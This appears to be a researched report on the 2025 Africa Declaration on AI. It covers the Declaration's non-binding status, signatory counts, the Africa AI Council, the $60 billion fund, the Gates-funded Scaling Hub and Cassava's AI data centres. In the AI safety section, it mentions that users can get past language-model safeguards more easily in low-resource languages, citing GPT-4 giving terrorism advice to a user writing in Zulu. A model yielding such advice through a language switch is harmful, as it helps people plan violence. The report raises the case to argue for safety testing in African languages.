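A treaty is a written agreement, whatever its title, that states intend to be binding under international law. The Declaration ends like a treaty, with the "undersigned ministers and officials" signing it, "duly authorized to that effect". Digital Policy Alert's *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed Africa Declaration*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, classifies it as a "bi- or plurilateral agreement".

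The rest of the text suggests that the declaration is a political statement, because it has no clauses on ratification, entry into force, withdrawal or disputes, which treaties normally contain. It also lacks deadlines, budgets by country, reporting duties and means of enforcement. If a government never builds or pays for a data centre, the other signatories have no deadline to cite and no procedure for holding it to the promise. The nearest thing to a reporting duty was Rugege's request that participants bring news of progress to the next meeting.

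For comparison, the Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI, human rights and democracy in May 2024. Okolo and Raji call it the first binding international instrument on AI governance and report that no African country had signed it by July 2025.

Non-binding commitments of this kind, which lawyers call soft law, are common in African AI policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found significant evidence of soft law in the continent's national strategies and policies, and considered these a sign of tangible progress. The Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge was more critical of the African Union's output, finding that 99 documents were mostly broad digital policies and communiqués, with non-binding mandates, overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination. The Declaration could still have practical effects if governments write its commitments into their laws and budgets.

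### Who signed

The list that AI Expo Africa reproduces has 54 names: 52 states, the African Union and Smart Africa. CIL (2025), the newsletter of a centre for international law in Singapore, gives the same breakdown. Three of the African Union's 55 member states are missing from the list: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic, which claims Western Sahara and is not a member of the United Nations.

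Other sources give different totals. The French law firm DDG, in *The African Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), counted 54 African states as well as the African Union and Smart Africa, apparently mistaking the number of signatories for the number of countries. Werner and Matata, in *Africa’s journey toward ethical AI adoption*, counted all 55 African Union members as signatories, perhaps because the Union itself had signed. iAfrica gave 52 of 54 African nations, which is correct if the Sahrawi Republic is excluded.

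The figure of 49 is more puzzling. Okolo gave it in her Brookings article, and she and Raji repeated it in 2026, citing C4IR Rwanda. Her count deserves some attention because she attended the summit, but the two works share an author, so neither independently confirms the other. Neither identifies the missing states. Omilana had already reported 54 signatories on 8 April, so the difference cannot be due to countries joining later in the year. The published list is better evidence because anyone can count the names.

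It is uncertain whether all 52 states signed in person. CADE's *The Africa Declaration on AI* reports that delegates signed at the summit on 4 April, and Deneys reports that representatives of 52 countries were in Kigali that day. But the list names only the countries, not the people who signed for them. Etyang counted over 20 African leaders at the launch and named ICT ministers from Rwanda, Togo, Ghana, Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire. Less senior officials may have signed for the other countries, or some governments may have agreed remotely. C4IR Rwanda wrote on its web page of the Declaration's "announcement" and did not describe a signing ceremony.

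Congo's absence came during a war in the east of the country. In February 2025 the M23 rebels, whom United Nations experts say Rwanda supports, were closing in on the city of Bukavu. Congo's president, Félix Tshisekedi, stayed away from that month's African Union summit, where the conflict dominated discussions, as NTV Uganda reported in *DRC conflict dominates AU Summit discussions as Tshisekedi boycotts*.

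Accounts of the Declaration do not give Congo's reasons for not signing. Okolo linked the war only to the low turnout of foreign funders and African Union staff. Tanzania's absence from the signatories is also unexplained. C4IR Rwanda had listed Tanzania's education minister, Adolf Mkenda, among the summit's "thought leaders".

### How lawyers and researchers judged it

The two law firms were enthusiastic. Deneys called the signing "a monumental leap into the future" and hoped the fund would pay for AI models trained on African data. DDG considered the Declaration the most ambitious and unified AI policy framework Africa had produced, and "not merely a statement of intent". That assessment is generous, and DDG also wrote that the Declaration "creates" a pan-African governance body, although in the passage it quoted as support, the signatories only endorse one.

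The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer was friendly but more sceptical in *The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He found "a bit of everything" in the declaration, which he considered necessary and expected. He thought it might usefully give African states room to develop AI not entirely dominated by larger powers with their own agendas. He also quoted Steve Mbego of CIO Africa, who called the document bold and comprehensive but "very, very fluffy in parts".

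Okolo considered the Declaration the continent's first cohesive agreement on AI, and thought its success would depend on what the signatories did next. She pointed out that there was little public information about how governments had carried out earlier declarations, including those from Bletchley Park and New Delhi, or what had become of the promised money. CIPESA also counted the Declaration among the "important steps" taken in Kigali, but wanted governments to pay for research, skills and internet access.

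The critics have the stronger argument about the text, though its vagueness probably helped to attract so many signatures. Fifty-two governments, most of them without an AI policy, could agree to build data centres because the text did not oblige any of them to pay for one. National budgets and dates would have made it easier to hold governments to their commitments, but almost certainly far fewer would have signed.

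## The council, the fund and the investments announced

The Africa AI Council has made the most visible progress of the new institutions in the Declaration. By December 2026 it had 15 members, a two-year action plan and six working groups. The $60 billion fund is harder to trace. Two smaller projects had clearer backers from the start. The Gates Foundation promised up to $7.5 million for an AI Scaling Hub in Rwanda, and Masiyiwa's company Cassava was already planning AI data centres with the American chip-maker Nvidia.

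### The Africa AI Council

Smart Africa presented the council at a meeting on AI in Rabat in February 2025 and promised to unveil its 15 members in Kigali, according to Capital Business' *Africa AI Council launched to boost continental competitiveness*. C4IR Rwanda and Qhala were to help develop its strategy and operations. Qhala, with start-up money from the Gates Foundation, was preparing an AI governance toolkit for the council, an AI talent readiness index, and a framework for a pan-African research centre.

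On the first day of the summit, Smart Africa's steering committee met separately in Kigali and approved the creation of the Africa AI Council, as Njoya reported in *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council* (2025). No council members appeared in Kigali. The council was to coordinate African work on computing infrastructure, data, skills, industrial uses and governance. The committee told Smart Africa's secretariat to consult member states and bring an operating plan to the alliance's own conference, the Transform Africa Summit, which was expected to take place in Kigali that July, according to CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council*.

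The Declaration's signatories endorsed the council the next day. The council then had approval and a purpose but no members or operating plan, although ENA's *Global AI Summit on Africa Concludes by Launching Africa’s AI Council* (2025) treated it as already operating. A month later, *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) noted that the council's agenda was still not public.

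Smart Africa then invited nominations for the council and its working groups. iAfrica gave the deadline as 12 September 2025 and said the alliance wanted researchers, entrepreneurs, policy experts and others with a record of leadership in AI or digital policy. More than 400 people of 57 nationalities applied, so at least a few came from outside Africa. Smart Africa, the African Union Commission and the International Telecommunication Union ran the selection. Biometric Update's *Major AI, DPI initiatives to support Africa single digital market unveiled* (2025) reported that Smart Africa's board unveiled the council at the Transform Africa Summit, which eventually took place in Conakry, Guinea, in November. The names below come from the alliance's press release, published on allAfrica as *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025).

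| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Ministers (7) | Sid Ali Zerrouki (Algeria), Boukar Michel (Chad), William Kabogo (Kenya), Bosun Tijani (Nigeria), Paula Ingabire (Rwanda), Cina Lawson (Togo), Tatenda Mavetera (Zimbabwe) |
| Companies (4) | Alex Okosi (Google), Akua Gyekye (Microsoft), Yasser Shaker (Orange Middle East and Africa), Karim Beguir (InstaDeep) |
| Research and languages (2) | Vukosi Marivate (University of Pretoria), Chenai Chair (Masakhane African Languages Hub) |
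| Philanthropy (1) | Paulin Basinga (Gates Foundation) |
| Media (1) | Walid Naffati (Tunisie Haut Débit) |

Smart Africa calls the eight members who are not ministers "independent", which can only mean independent of governments. The council will advise on markets, investment and regulation. The members from Google and Microsoft know the technology and may help to attract investment, but both companies sell cloud services and AI models, so they have a direct interest in questions such as how strictly governments apply "Africa-first" procurement. The Gates Foundation also has several roles, having supported the drafting of the Declaration and Qhala's work for the council. None of the council's 15 members comes from a trade union, although the summit's theme was the workforce.

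The council can only make recommendations. It answers to the Smart Africa alliance, whose board set it up and includes 42 heads of state. Since 52 states endorsed the council by signing the Declaration, at least ten signatories have no head of state on that board. The African Union's part in choosing the members may give the council some standing in those countries.

### What the council has done since

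The council held its inaugural meeting on 24 January 2026, according to *Zerrouki appointed member of Africa AI Council* (Algérie Presse Service, 2026). It was presumably online, because the members first met in person in March, during the mobile industry's annual congress in Barcelona. Didier Nkurikiyimfura, Smart Africa's director for emerging technologies and AI, spoke afterwards of progress on coordinating policy, building skills and strengthening partnerships. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) reports no specific decisions.

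On 5 March, Smart Africa and MeetKai, a Los Angeles company, announced an agreement to run a pilot in five African countries under the council's oversight, as We Are Tech Africa's *Smart Africa, MeetKai Launch Sovereign AI Infrastructure Pilot in Five African Countries* (2026) reported. MeetKai is to supply what it calls sovereign AI stacks, in which a government controls where the data is stored, how the models are developed and which applications run on them. The systems are meant to work in African languages and automate public services in health, agriculture, education and administration. The partners had not yet named the countries but expected to do so within weeks.

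The pilot would reduce governments' dependence on foreign cloud providers, though they would still depend on an American company for the AI system. It also gives the council the job of supervising a supplier, which is unusual for an advisory body. To do this properly, the council would need access to the contracts and some power to demand changes, and We Are Tech Africa did not report whether it has either.

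In July 2026 the members met in Geneva, alongside a United Nations conference on the information society. They adopted a roadmap and action plan for the next two years and set up six committees to carry out the African AI strategy. The Algerian ministry called this "the actual launch of the council's work", according to Algerian Radio's *Zerrouki Participates in Geneva in the Second Meeting* (2026). The ministry counted the Geneva meeting as the second, so it seems to have left out either the January or the Barcelona session.

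Before the council met in Geneva, officials and journalists had already described it as launched in Rabat, Kigali and Conakry. The Geneva meeting is probably best described as the launch, since the council left it with a programme of work. The meeting took place 15 months after the Kigali summit and 17 months after the announcement in Rabat.

The most recent addition is the "AI Leaders Collective", which Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance, partners in an existing data policy network, launched on 1 December 2026. It will connect the council's working groups with officials, researchers and companies elsewhere. Each group chooses a practical question, and the participants spend a short period comparing what has worked and failed. In *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026), Africapreneurs expected the results to be easier to follow than broad declarations, but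 noted that the partners had not given dates for the first rounds or explained how they would choose participants.

Most of this activity has been organizational. Accounts of the council's meetings describe committees, plans and partnerships, but no recommendation that a government has adopted. The council's action plan was five months old, so this is less surprising than it would be if the council had begun work in early 2025, as Smart Africa had first suggested.

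### The proposal for an AI safety group

Wiaterek and colleagues wanted the council to address AI safety before its agenda was settled. Their brief, which the Brookings Institution published on 7 May 2025, proposed two bodies.

The first was a temporary working group, which the council could assemble quickly from African safety experts. It would develop a common African position on AI's risks, advise the council and represent it in international discussions. The second was a permanent regional task force, which the working group would help establish. Its experts would check that AI models used in Africa met safety standards and study how the risks differed between countries. They would also help governments build their own safety units. Once those units existed, the task force would gradually become a forum for them to share methods.

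Wiaterek and colleagues argued for a regional body mainly because governments could act sooner and at lower cost by pooling experts. Recommended timetables for building national AI governance run from 12 months to more than 24, and many African countries lack the specialists to go faster. The researchers suggested building on existing centres, such as the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute.

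They also argued that Africa could not rely on safety work done elsewhere. Language models perform worse in African languages than in English, and are more likely to generate false claims. Users can also get around a model's safeguards more easily in languages with little training data. In one documented case, OpenAI's GPT-4, now an old model, gave advice on committing terrorism when the user wrote in Zulu. A developer who tests mainly in English could miss such failures, which is a good reason to test in African languages.

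Wiaterek and colleagues also raised wider concerns in the brief, pointing to AI-generated avatars that had spread disinformation in Burkina Faso and to the possible use of AI in armed conflict and attacks on infrastructure. They warned that advanced AI could cause large-scale devastation, or even human extinction, before its promised benefits arrived. They expected the harm to fall disproportionately on Africa because the least prepared countries would have the most trouble coping. This is plausible, but they had less direct evidence for it than for the failures in African languages. A regional task force would also have less power over these wider risks. It could test a chatbot in Zulu or Hausa, but it could do much less about how a company in California trains its most powerful models.

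The council has no working group dedicated to safety. Its six groups cover infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance, which correspond to six of the Declaration's seven headings. The governance group could still take up the proposal, since iAfrica described its remit as regulation, standards, policy frameworks and ethics. Wiaterek and colleagues had themselves predicted that the council would concentrate on innovation and probably avoid positions calling for heavy regulation.

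### The $60 billion fund

Ingabire told the opening plenary that she hoped the summit would create an AI fund. According to allAfrica, she wanted African countries and their partners to commit to raising money for compute, talent and energy. The signatories agreed the next day that a $60 billion fund "will be established", but did not specify who would establish it.

Press reports differed on whether the fund had been established. African Business reported a resolution "establishing" it, and in the same sentence expressed hope that "hard cash" would follow. ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund* more cautiously described it as "set to be established". Neither article named a manager or a contributor for the fund.

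Divided equally among the 52 signatory states, the $60 billion comes to about $1.15 billion each, more than many could afford. Most of the capital would therefore have to come from investors and lenders. After the summit, allAfrica cited experts who suggested raising long-term capital from international organizations through intermediaries, and pooling African capital to pay for data centres.

Global Africa Business Initiative's *Unstoppable Africa 2025* (2025) reported that the Africa Finance Corporation, which invests in infrastructure, had identified at least $1.17 trillion held by the continent's institutional investors. Much of it was in short-term assets with low yields. The AI fund's $60 billion would be about 5% of the total. But pension funds have to pay pensions, and their trustees would want to know what the AI fund intended to buy and what return it expected. A data centre with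 long-term customers might suit them, but grants to universities would not. The Declaration covers both kinds of spending without separating them.

Investors would also want to know who controlled the money. News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality*, a commentary on the plan, named corruption as a risk and called for strict governance rules, public disclosure of every investment and outside audits protected from national politics. It recommended shared computing infrastructure, research grants and support for start-ups rather than prestige projects and "politically branded AI hubs". A fund could hardly meet those conditions without publishing its rules.

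It is uncertain whether anyone has paid into the fund since April 2025. Meanwhile, the African Development Bank and UNDP launched their own plan, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, at a forum in Nairobi in February 2026, and a UNDP delegation visited the bank in October to move the initiative "from launch to delivery", according to UNDP (2026).

In November, Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the bank, proposed another fund, of $10 billion, for African AI and frontier technology. It would anchor a larger effort to raise $50 billion over ten years for science, technology and industry. Odoh (2026), in *Former AfDB President Adesina Proposes $10bn To Fund Africa’s AI Technology*, reported that he warned Africa would depend on other countries if it failed to invest.

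Adesina's larger target of $50 billion is close to the $60 billion Kigali figure, but he would use an anchor fund, in which a smaller amount of committed capital is meant to reassure and attract other investors. If the fund's $10 billion counts towards the $50 billion, each dollar in it would have to attract four more. His fund is also only a proposal, and $10 billion is still a lot to raise. But a former head of Africa's main development bank would have had less reason to propose a new fund if the $60 billion one had been investing on any scale, so his speech is indirect evidence that it was not.

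### The AI Scaling Hub

The Gates Foundation's pledge was at most one eight-thousandth of the proposed Africa AI Fund, but it had a donor, a recipient and a period. On 4 April 2025, Ingabire and Trevor Mundel, the foundation's president of global health, signed a memorandum of understanding to set up the hub at C4IR Rwanda. Sugira reported that the foundation promised up to $7.5 million over three years.

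The hub's purpose is also narrower. It aims to find AI tools that have already worked in tests and help them reach many more people, beginning with health care, agriculture and education. Developers often find this step difficult. A tool that works in a few clinics during a trial may need a permanent budget, trained staff and a connection to the health ministry's records before every clinic can use it. Mundel said the hub would "break down barriers to scale", and Ingabire hoped solutions would spread from Rwanda to the rest of the continent.

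Neither of them named the first tools or set a target for how many people should use them. Without such targets, it will be hard to judge whether the hub has succeeded. It would be better to measure whether patients, farmers and pupils did better with the tools than without them than to count the projects the hub supports. If the three years began with the signing, the hub was a little past its midpoint in December 2026. It is not clear how much of the money the foundation has paid out, since "up to" sets only a ceiling.

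Rwanda's hub was to be the first of several. The ministry said only that "conversations" about similar hubs were under way in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria. The $7.5 million was for Rwanda alone, so the Kigali agreement did not commit the foundation to paying for the others.

### Cassava and Nvidia

Cassava announced its project the week before the summit, so it was not a result of the meeting, though the company's founder, Masiyiwa, spoke on the presidential panel. Cassava planned to install Nvidia's chips and software at its data centre in South Africa by June 2025, and later at its sites in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, according to African Business' *Cassava and Nvidia to launch Africa’s ‘first AI factory’*. An "AI factory" here is a data centre equipped to train and run AI models. Businesses, governments and researchers would pay Cassava to use the machines over its fibre network instead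 of buying their own.

That might appeal to them because the equipment is expensive. Cassava might be paying up to $40,000 for each Nvidia chip, according to Africa Is Country's *Africa and the AI race* (2025). At that price, the Gates Foundation's whole pledge to the AI Scaling Hub would buy fewer than 190 chips, before the cost of buildings, cooling and electricity.

Alex Tsado, co-founder of Alliance4AI, an organization of African AI engineers, argued that computer scientists would have more reason to collect African data once they had machines that could process it. If he is right, new computing capacity would also help with the shortage of data, provided that researchers could afford the service. Cassava has to recover what it spends, and the Declaration's promise of affordable access for universities and start-ups does not bind private companies.

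Cassava also promised to keep data within Africa's borders, which depends on where the machines are, and to strengthen the continent's "digital independence". The second promise is harder to keep because Cassava has its headquarters in Britain and relies on Nvidia, an American company that makes 85% of chips of this kind, according to Africa Is a Country. African customers would gain a provider closer to home, but Nvidia and the American government, through its export rules, could still affect what that provider can offer.

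The project's timetable has become less specific. In September 2025, three months after the South African deadline, Masiyiwa told a business forum in New York that steps were under way to establish a network of AI factories, which would be complete by the end of 2026. In its account of the forum, the organizer, Global Africa Business Initiative, did not mention the June target or report how many chips were already in use. It described the network as still to be established, which suggests that most of the work lay ahead. As of early December 2026, the new deadline was less than a month away.

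### Plans for another summit

Rugege asked participants to report progress at the next meeting, but The New Times did not report a date or host for it. Much of the later work on these subjects has taken place at events run by other organizers. Smart Africa introduced the council at its Conakry conference, which had the theme "AI for Africa: Innovate Locally, Impact Globally", according to Biometric Update. The African Development Bank and UNDP chose Nairobi for their financing initiative, and the council adopted its action plan in Geneva.
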